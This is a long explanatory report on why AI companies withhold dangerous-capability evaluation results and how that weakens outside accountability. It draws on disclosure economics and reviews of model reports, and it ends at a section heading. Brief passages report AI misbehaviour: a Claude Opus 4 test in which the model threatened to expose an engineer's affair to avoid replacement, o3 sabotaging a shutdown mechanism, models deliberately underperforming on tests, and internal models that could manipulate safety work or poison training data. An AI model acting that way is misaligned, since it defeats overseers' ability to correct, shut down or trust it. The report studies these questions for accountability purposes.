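# The accountability costs of withholding frontier AI evaluation results

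## What AI companies test for and what they can leave out

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or automating AI research. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these dangerous capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. Companies publish some results and withhold others. Supporters of fuller publication argue that outsiders cannot otherwise check a company's safety claims. Opponents answer that published results can help attackers, expose trade secrets or push rival developers to move faster.

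Many developers describe their testing in a safety framework, a published policy that says which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model-testing organisation METR, compares twelve such frameworks. Nine of them set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. The wording varies, including in the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the version METR quotes, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with undergraduate-level technical training to make and use such weapons. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Neither threshold specifies a test score, so each company has to decide what score would meet it.

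### From the test run to the release decision

A hypothetical company has just trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help novices make a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the kinds of test that developers commonly use. The company's testers start with the simplest kind, running standard biology question sets and comparing the scores with those of an older model that the company already considers safe. The new model scores higher, so the comparison can't show that it is safe too. The testers then ask biosecurity experts what stops novices in practice. The experts name laboratory skill, and the testers find that the model can coach a beginner through a laboratory protocol.

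The last and most expensive test simulates the threat. Suppose forty volunteers with little training attempt a harmless sequence of steps that resembles part of the real work, twenty with the model and twenty with only a search engine. Nine of those with the model finish, against four of those without it. A reader told only that the success rate more than doubled could not know that, with groups this small, a gap at least that wide would turn up by chance in about one trial in six even if the model made no difference.

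The result also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal during a test can look like inability. Anthropic (2023) warned about such false negatives in its first safety framework. It said its testers should come close to matching the company's best techniques, since anyone who stole the model could retrain it. The Frontier Model Forum report adds that a model may deliberately underperform. For reasons like these, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating any result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

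The same paper argues that companies should publish results from the model both before and after they add safeguards such as refusals and filters. These are called pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. If nine volunteers finish with the unprotected model and only four with the protected one, the safeguards have removed the whole measured advantage, as long as nobody finds a way around them. If a company published only the post-mitigation results, readers couldn't tell whether the model was weak or whether safeguards were limiting a strong one.

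The company must then use the test results to make a decision. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It set its biological safeguards accordingly. A company can also release a model with different safeguards for different users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic released the next model in two versions. Fable 5.2, open to the public, blocks most biology research tasks and sends them to an older model, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

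A model report, also called a system card or model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic also writes periodic risk reports, in which it argues about the danger from all its models together. Under its current safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every released model, as well as any internal model (one the company uses but has not released) that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

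### What a company can withhold

"Withholding the results" can mean several things, and a company may publish one part of a result without the rest.

| What a company can withhold | What outsiders would miss in the imagined test |
|---|---|
| That a test took place | The existence of the volunteer trial |
| Whether the model crossed a threshold | The company's verdict on the trial |
| The score | Nine out of twenty with the model, four out of twenty without |
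| The method and elicitation | The size of the groups, the time allowed, whether the model could refuse |
| The test questions and transcripts | The laboratory steps and the model's advice to the volunteers |
| The reasoning from score to decision | Why nine out of twenty did or did not count as significant help |
| All results on internal models | Any test of a stronger model that only the company's staff use |

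Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model report.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of the two levels in its framework. The public had this finding and a list of new precautions, but no scores. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the finding on September 3, the day the model came out.

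A company can also publish many scores without making its reasoning clear. Anthropic reported that in biological evaluations of Mythos 5.2, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its threshold for novel weapons. The AI commentator Zvi agreed with that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it.

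Internal models are the largest potential gap, because a company has no product launch to attach a report to. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research inside a company could manipulate safety work or poison the training data of its successors. They found little guidance on what developers should disclose about internal models.

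### Who needs the results

The public needs to know whether a product on sale has a dangerous ability and whether the company kept its own rules. Few people will read a laboratory protocol, so the verdict and a plain account of the reasons may be enough for the public. Some people need more information, and need it sooner. Transformer argues that when a company finds that its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts must hear of it at once so that they can prepare defences.

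Regulators need results, including those for internal models, to decide whether to intervene, regardless of what the law now requires companies to hand over. Watchdog groups can't compel companies to disclose anything, so they rely on published evidence, which must include enough of the method and reasoning for them to test a company's conclusion against its own data. MCNAIR attempted this in its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. The group examined Anthropic's public evidence and observed that the judgement rested mostly on the model's failures in exercises with human experts and non-experts, and much less on automated tests.

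Confidential reviewers are outside evaluators who see non-public evidence under an agreement that limits what they may publish. They can in principle examine everything in the table, but their usefulness to everyone else depends on what they may say about it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that risk reports still rest largely on what the company says about itself, and outside review is one remedy for that.

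Shevlane and colleagues want developers to share alarming results with one another, so that a second company does not unknowingly train a system with the same fault. But sharing these results may also show rivals how far ahead a developer is.

### The reasons for withholding

Companies and researchers give three main reasons for withholding results. One is to prevent misuse. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a set of test questions can serve as training data for a dangerous model, and that a good elicitation technique works as well for an attacker as for a tester. Even a result published without these details may carry some danger. They compare this to the first nuclear weapons, where by one account the most valuable secret in the 1940s was that the bomb could be built.

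Trade secrets are a separate matter. Charnock and colleagues write that a company describing its internal models could give away how it divides its computing power, which new models it is training, and where it uses AI in its own work. That loss falls first on the company and has to be weighed against what society gains from knowing.

The remaining reason is that publishing results could accelerate the race between developers, in which each may cut safety work to stay ahead. Shevlane and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Test results published before release could alert competitors to a coming product, and they might rush out their own. Scores on dangerous tasks also tend to rise with general ability, so a developer could learn from a competitor's scores that it has fallen behind and sacrifice safety to catch up.

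The main argument against publishing results is that doing so could accelerate a race between AI companies. It is the main one because it applies to the parts of a result that outsiders most want. A company can usually address the worry about misuse by publishing the score without the laboratory steps, and it can leave out a training method while still reporting whether the model crossed a threshold. But if the argument about racing is right, publishing the score or the threshold finding may itself cause the harm. Anthropic's current framework lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redacting specific information before publication. It does not list acceleration, but the list is expressly open-ended, so the omission is only weak evidence about how the company decides what to redact.

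### How publication became a promise

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the US government (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The preamble of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) includes a duty to make the results of risk assessments public, but the commitment itself is narrower. The companies promised a report for each significant new public release, with dangerous capability evaluations included only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They could judge for themselves what was responsible, and they did not have to report on models they kept internal.

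Anthropic published the first safety framework that September. The company promised to give evaluation results to its board promptly. It would also share them publicly after release "where possible", sometimes with a delay "if it serves a broad safety interest". OpenAI published its own framework in December.

The promise spread at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) commits them to public transparency about how they do this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies should still give the withheld detail to "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Misuse and trade secrets plainly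 fit the exception, and "increase risk" is broad enough to cover acceleration too.

Later frameworks kept much of this discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's statement that it would "aim to share" relevant information with governments if a model reached a critical capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That information "may include" evaluation results. The assessment found no commitment by the company to publish evaluation reports when it deployed a model, and gave it 50 percent for sharing its results.

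### Why timing matters

After most industrial accidents, investigators can establish the cause, victims can be compensated and the rules can be changed before the next one. That doesn't work if the first serious accident does permanent damage, which AI companies' own policies treat as a possibility. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that irreversibility is one of five criteria a capability must meet before OpenAI classes it as a relevant risk. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading "irreversibly" to higher odds of a later global catastrophe. Evaluation results published after a model's release may come too late for objections to prevent such harm, and for an internal model it may be too late once staff start using it.

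The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens the case against publication as well as the case for it. If an early disclosure led a rival to skip a test, and the untested model then did permanent harm, a better-informed public could not undo it. Irreversibility alone is therefore not enough to determine whether companies should publish. The choice also depends on how often outside scrutiny would catch a dangerous mistake in time and how much publication would speed up a rival.

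## How missing results weaken outside checks

Outsiders can catch a company's mistake only if they know what the company promised in its safety framework, what it tested, what results it got, how it interpreted them and what it then decided. METR's note *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, included in its *Updates* for June 2025, gives the organisation's views on which information lets outsiders see the risks.

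In the imagined volunteer trial, nine of twenty novices succeeded with the model and four of twenty succeeded without it. Suppose the company's framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that gives novices "meaningful help", but the company releases this model without those safeguards.

### Retracing the decision

An outsider would start with the version of the framework that applied when the tests began. If the company changed "meaningful help" to "decisive help" after seeing the nine successes, and only the new wording is public, the company will appear to have kept its promise in releasing the model.

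Without a record of what the company tested, outsiders can't tell whether a test had a reassuring result or never took place. The company may also have tested an early version of the model, or one that refused to answer the volunteers. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use a model widely. If a test is undated, outsiders can't check whether the company did so.

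A company that ran three trials could publish only the result of the one that went well. It could also get a number wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 originally gave incorrect figures for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic published the correct figures that August, in its report on the next model, and corrected the original in September. Outsiders would have no way to notice an error in an unpublished score, so it could stand indefinitely.

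Outsiders who have the scores also need to know how the company interpreted them. It could have treated nine against four as meaningful help or as chance. If the company gives only its verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it set a passing mark in advance or chose one that the model would meet. An analyst quoted in Transformer could not work out from OpenAI's published tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either.

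The last step is the decision whether to proceed. A hidden breach here would be the clearest of all, because the company would be going ahead without the safeguards it promised after its own testers had concluded that the model crossed the threshold. Outsiders can probe some of the safeguards on a publicly released model, but they may not even know that an internal model exists.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by keeping old copies of a framework and running their own tests on a released model. But they can't reconstruct the company's reasoning or repeat a pre-mitigation test on a model they can only access through its safeguards.

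### Why silence is hard to read

One response to a missing result is to assume the worst. Economists worked out in the early 1980s when that assumption is sound. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) showed that buyers in his model expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. They mark down a silent seller's product so far that the seller does better by revealing the truth, even when it is bad. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, traces the argument to Milgrom and to Sanford Grossman, who published his own version, also in 1981.

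In a hypothetical market, many companies each have one model, and the models' risks are spread evenly from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most dangerous). Each company knows its model's risk, wants to look as safe as possible and can publish the figure truthfully at no cost. Outsiders assume that a silent company has the average risk of all the silent companies.

Suppose companies' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and outsiders assume that each silent company has the average risk of all silent companies. If every company stays silent, that average is 0.5. Companies with risks below 0.5 would look safer by publishing, so they publish. The remaining silent companies average 0.75, so those below 0.75 now have a reason to publish too. The average then rises to 0.875, and the process continues until only the company at 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If AI companies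 behaved this way, they would publish without a law requiring it, because outsiders would take silence as a sign of high risk.

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if publishing costs something. The cost might be a trade secret lost or, as opponents of publication fear, help to a competitor. Let it be 0.2 on the same scale as the risk, so that a company publishing a risk of 0.3 ends up as badly off as if outsiders thought its risk was 0.5. Call *t* the risk at which a company doesn't mind whether it publishes. Publishing leaves it at *t* + 0.2. Staying silent leaves it at the average of all the risks from *t* to 1, which is (1 + *t*)/2. Setting the two equal gives:

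*t* + 0.2 = (1 + *t*)/2

2*t* + 0.4 = 1 + *t*

*t* = 0.6

Companies with a risk above 0.6 withhold their results, and outsiders estimate the risk of each at 0.8. That estimate is too low for a company whose true risk is 0.95 and too high for one at 0.65. The company at 0.65 still doesn't publish, because the publishing cost of 0.2 would bring its total to 0.85, which is worse than being rated 0.8. Cutting the cost to 0.1 would raise the cutoff to 0.8, while at a cost of 0.5 or more no company would publish.

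Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* points out that publication changes which companies look safe but not how safe companies look on average, so as a group they only lose the cost of publishing. In the example, 60 percent of companies pay 0.2 each, and the average perceived risk is 0.5 whether they publish or not. They would all do better, on average, if they could commit in advance never to publish, though society may still gain from what they reveal.

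Ronald Dye found a different obstacle in 1985. Publishing can be free and companies will still hide bad results if outsiders don't know which companies have results at all. Suppose that half of them have never tested their models and cannot prove it. Out of 100 companies, 50 are untested, with an average risk of 0.5. Another 50(1 − *t*) have tested, found a risk above the cutoff *t* and kept quiet, and their average is (1 + *t*)/2. The average for everyone who is silent is therefore:

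[50 × 0.5 + 50(1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)/2] ÷ [50 + 50(1 − *t*)] = (2 − *t*²) ÷ (4 − 2*t*)

A company exactly at the cutoff looks equally risky either way, so this average must equal *t*:

2 − *t*² = 4*t* − 2*t*²

*t*² − 4*t* + 2 = 0

*t* = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59

Companies whose tests show a risk above about 0.59 stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that haven't tested. Of the 71 or so silent companies, about 21 are withholding bad results. Outsiders would assume a silent company's risk is 0.59 even if the company knows it is 0.95. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) says that such firms benefit from being grouped with firms that don't know their own risk.

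When fewer companies are untested, a company that withholds its results is less able to pass as one of them. If only 10 in 100 were untested, the cutoff would rise to 0.76, and if outsiders knew exactly who had tested, unravelling would start again. Merely confirming that a test took place is therefore very useful, and it reveals no laboratory steps. Proving that a company holds no results is harder. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor couldn't certify this, whereas a government can demand documents and testimony under oath.

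METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This statement helps readers interpret the redactions, but it can't cover evidence that a company never showed METR.

Smith suggests explaining a firm's silence by the downsides of disclosure when the firm clearly has the information, and by Dye's model when outsiders can't tell whether it does. By that rule, a company that promised to test every major release but publishes no score probably saw some downside to publishing. Dye's explanation fits internal AI models better, because outsiders often don't know whether anyone has tested them.

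### Where the models fall short

In both models, whatever a company publishes is true and complete. An AI company could mislead readers with a true score from a test with poor elicitation, or it could be vague. Verrecchia's survey covers a 1986 model by Milgrom and John Roberts in which a manager may not lie but may say that earnings will be "at least" some figure. Investors who assume the worst that the statement allows still arrive at the truth. Readers who did the same with "our model is below the threshold" would take it to mean just below. But they would need to know where the threshold is, and AI companies generally don't attach a score to their thresholds.

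The models' predictions also depend on readers being sceptical of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, much as the theory predicts. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who follow AI companies get little such feedback, since they rarely learn later what a silent company knew.

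Not every company wants a low score, because customers and investors may welcome a high one as a sign of general ability. An outsider who sees no score may not know whether the company is hiding a danger or a weakness.

The downsides of publishing probably vary from result to result, though Smith says critics often assume they don't. In biology, the most alarming result may also be the most useful to an attacker. If so, a reader who always assumed the worst about missing results would punish some companies for being careful.

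Managers issue gloomy forecasts more often than models of voluntary disclosure predict, according to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they stay quiet. If reputation also matters to AI companies, outsiders should worry more about silence from a company that usually reports its bad results than from one that never has.

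### The penalty for candour

Publishing unfavorable test results can hurt a developer, as Anthropic found in May 2025. Its 120-page report on Claude Opus 4 described a test set in a fictional company. The model had access to emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down.

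Within days, the blackmail made headlines, including Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and, in Fortune, Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025). Some people on social media said the findings made users distrust both the model and Anthropic.

In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a follow-up article for Fortune, Goldman (2025) thought other companies would probably now say less to avoid the same treatment. Before the launch, Anthropic's product lead Michael Gerstenhaber had told her that openness was meant to pressure every developer to become safer.

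There is little evidence that the backlash silenced anyone. Goldman's examples of reticence are the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing one for GPT-4.1. Both date from March and April, so the headlines in May can't have caused them. Anthropic didn't stop reporting either, and METR was still reviewing new risk reports from the company in November 2026. The blackmail test also evaluated alignment rather than dangerous abilities, and a finding that a model could help build a weapon might be received differently.

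The episode does show how a company that searches hard for bad behaviour and reports it can seem worse than one that doesn't search. That same week Palisade Research, an outside testing group, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even after instructions to allow the shutdown. Someone who had seen just the stories about Claude could easily have thought that only Anthropic's models resisted shutdown.

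Some people who have worked at AI companies describe this kind of pressure. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post that its author calls speculative in places, collects several accounts. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met pushback when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its work on the subject, but that his experience might not be typical. A former policy researcher at the company said it was much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution.

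These are a few people's partly conflicting recollections, and they concern research papers more than test results. Still, an alarming evaluation result often presents a problem without a solution.

### Whether a duty to publish would discourage testing

A law could stop companies from hiding bad results but might still let them avoid testing. This is Polinsky and Shavell's main objection to compulsory disclosure, and the example with 50 untested companies shows how it works.

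When publication is voluntary and a company tests its model, outsiders will see the model's true risk if it is below 0.59 and assume a risk of 0.59 if it is higher. Averaged over all the results the company might get, the apparent risk is 0.41. Outsiders also assume 0.59 if the company doesn't test. Testing therefore lowers the apparent risk by about 0.17 on average, and the company will test if doing so costs less than that.

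If companies must publish whatever they find, good and bad results average out, so a company that tests can expect an apparent risk of 0.5. An untested company also appears to have a risk of 0.5, because companies with bad results can no longer pass as untested. Testing therefore doesn't make a company look safer on average. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing still has some value because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price, but that value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure. They conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on the circumstances.

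Their argument probably applies less strongly to AI companies. In their model, information about risk is valuable because it helps customers decide what to buy. When they add safety precautions to the model, the firm has to choose them before it learns how dangerous its product is. An AI company tests partly to choose its safeguards, so it has a reason to test even if it must publish the result. Most victims of an attack with a biological weapon would also not be the company's customers, so bad news about that risk is worth more to society than it is in a model where its only use is to put off buyers.

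Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice of rule makes no difference if firms must pay for all the harm their products do, whether or not they were careful. Customers then do not need to know the risk, because they will get compensation. That is little help with a catastrophe, which could cost more than any company can pay.

The more direct answer is to require companies to run tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would not discourage testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they note that testing rules tend to be narrow in practice. American bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for heavier riders. Mattress makers had to expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes but did not have to check whether the smoke was toxic. An AI company could satisfy a similar rule with a standard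 question set and very little elicitation.

Economic theory offers arguments both for and against mandatory disclosure. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concludes from a model that compulsory disclosure is good for society when it applies to sellers, and that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information. However, *On closed-door AI safety research* warns that if companies had a legal duty to publish safety research, they might relabel it as ordinary development work or do less of it. Neither argument rests on data about how AI companies have responded to such a duty. A duty to publish could plausibly reduce testing, but nobody can yet say how large that risk is.

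### Vioxx, Volkswagen and tobacco

In several older industries, companies knew about a danger before the public did. Polinsky and Shavell cite the lawsuits over tobacco and Vioxx as examples of the legal threat firms face if they fail to disclose risks. Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller, in 2004 after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to run cleanly only while the test lasted.

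*On closed-door AI safety research* uses General Motors as an example of a failure at the decision stage. The company knew that a weak ignition switch could cut a car's engine and disable its airbags while someone was driving, but about ten years passed before it recalled 2.5 million vehicles. It eventually paid compensation on 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths.

These cases prove that companies sometimes conceal evidence of serious harm, but they can't show how often. They are famous because the concealment failed, so the list leaves out companies that kept quiet for good reasons and those whose secrets never came out.

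The General Motors and Volkswagen cases also became public in ways that may not work for AI. Investigators and courts could work back from deaths that had occurred in General Motors' cars over a period of years. A single AI catastrophe would provide no such series of warnings. Researchers caught Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads and measuring the exhaust. Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way, but not one that a company uses only internally. Volkswagen had also broken a numerical limit, whereas an outsider who suspects an AI company must first establish what "meaningful help" means.

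In another respect, the comparison is too harsh on AI companies. Publishing the details of a biological evaluation might help someone build a weapon, which isn't a risk when publishing the fault in an ignition switch.

Self-driving cars may be a closer parallel, since their makers also build machine-learning systems and may withhold safety data without having done anything wrong. The same post describes a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies an edge. They also worried that the way a company collected and labelled its data would reveal how its models worked. The researchers proposed that companies share the knowledge essential to safety and keep their design insights private.

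## What outsiders can judge from published reports

Several groups have tried to check AI companies using only the companies' published documents. Some scored model reports on how well a reader could follow the tests. Others asked whether the results supported the company's conclusion, or searched safety frameworks for promises that anyone could verify.

### Following the test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for model reports, in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scored answers. The standard doesn't cover volunteer trials like the imagined one.

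| Group | Criteria | What a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would signal or rule out the ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were, what form they took, who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the grading was |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how the testers drew out its ability |
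| Performance | 3 | Typical scores, how uncertain they are, and how they changed under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, what it expects in the near future, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether they disagreed |

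Reviewers score each test separately, except that they can score interpretation once for the whole report. They give one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. One criterion covers the conditions in which human experts took the test. A company earns half a point for reporting the time allowed and the resources the experts could use. For the full point, it should also report how it motivated the experts and how long they spent on a typical question.

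STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, counts a report as sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. It allows a company to leave out dangerous details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them. The standard measures only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a weak test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of the people who wrote the standard, used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to score the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored independently, then all three settled any disagreements. They invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the scores.

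None of the reports came close to meeting the standard. For any single test, the Opus 4 report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The companies could improve considerably by copying one another, since for 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report earned full or partial credit. But no report printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

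These omissions can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed readers that it was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

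A different problem in OpenAI's o3 report was that one test's format may have been too easy to separate o3 from its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59 percent on questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format in which each question has one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring an existing standard.

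All three reports predate STREAM, so these scores can't show whether companies have adopted it since. Reed and colleagues also accept that others could reasonably score the reports differently. Their overall impression was that model reports had become more detailed over time.

### From results to conclusions

A reader may understand exactly how a test worked and still not see why the result means the model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman made this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025).

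One of his examples is OpenAI's biological testing of o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological weapons, which would take them past its High threshold. It published results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 scored so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, where it can no longer distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI still placed the model below the threshold, without explaining how it reached that decision from the scores or what scores would have changed it.

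Outsiders could check OpenAI's verdict only against the strong scores, which suggested the opposite. The verdict may still have been right, since a novice can fail in the laboratory for reasons that no written test captures. The phrase "on the cusp" was itself a warning.

His main cyber example concerns Capture the Flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. OpenAI said its models were not dangerous partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at the professional level. Yet Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, solved 70 percent of the professional challenges without using the internet. OpenAI did not say what percentage would count as sufficient, so readers cannot tell whether the model was close to a threshold of, say, 75 percent or well below one of 95 percent.

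Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models' capabilities through weak elicitation. Other researchers used better elicitation to raise the score on a set of Meta's cyber tests from 5 percent to 100 percent. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to give the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman said he picked these examples because they are bad, and that there is too little public information for a systematic survey.

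The companies' own documents contain partial answers. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for one of its models on some AI research tasks, while METR obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. That may explain the gap, but Anthropic did not say what made the scores different.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post gave a more general defence of high thresholds. The commenter argued that current tests don't require a model to remember and learn over a long project, as real work does, so a model could score highly and still be of limited use to an attacker. The commenter agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning. The argument supports setting high thresholds, but it doesn't help outsiders who don't know what the threshold is.

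The companies had not clearly fixed this fault by 2026. In some cases the problem went away because a company conceded that its model had the ability being tested. Anthropic conceded this for known weapons with Mythos 5.1, so it no longer had to explain why high scores on that question were reassuring. The problem then reappeared at the threshold for novel weapons, where Zvi complained about it in the case of Mythos 5.2.

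The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on evidence up to June 3 in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its expert panel found the same weakness across the industry: thresholds in safety frameworks were rarely quantitative. The institute noted that this had persisted since earlier editions.

### Results before and after safeguards

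Once a company concedes that a model has a dangerous ability, its case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards. Readers then need test results for the model both without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and with them (post-mitigation). In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published by early 2025 and found that they rarely gave both. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of its models but not on the version with safeguards, while Google reported only on the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Meta's entire public account of its chemical and biological testing of Llama 3.1 was one sentence saying that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious actors.

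Bowen and colleagues then ran an experiment on four released models. They had no access to the unprotected versions, so they measured ability indirectly, with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. These questions test knowledge relevant to weapons but are bland enough that the models almost never refuse them. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70 to 75 percent correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 percent.

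For the safeguard test, GPT-4o rewrote the questions as open requests of the kind a person planning harm might make. A filter classed 39 of them as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with half of these, and the other three models each complied with 10 to 15 percent.

It takes both the ability scores and the compliance rates to see that GPT-4o combined high ability with weak safeguards. A reader with only the ability scores would have judged GPT-4o and o1 equally risky, and one with only the compliance rates would have grouped o1 with Claude and Gemini. If the highest acceptable score on the chemistry test were 60 percent, GPT-4o would have needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might have been safe to offer through OpenAI's own servers. If the limit were 80 percent, all four models could have been released, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would still have been a bad sign for OpenAI's next,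 stronger model.

Bowen and colleagues present these figures as an illustration, not a safety verdict. Multiple-choice answers only roughly indicate how much a model could help a weapon maker, and 39 requests is a small set. GPT-4o also wrote the requests, so it may have phrased them in ways it was more likely to answer.

One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety. If the unprotected model can't do anything dangerous, it hardly matters whether the protected model refuses. The paper answers that refusal rates still show whether the safeguards would hold on a later model that has dangerous abilities. That is a reason to want both results, though a weaker one if the current model is harmless. Getting both results may also require a company to build an unprotected version specially for the test and then keep anyone from stealing it.

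### What the frameworks promise

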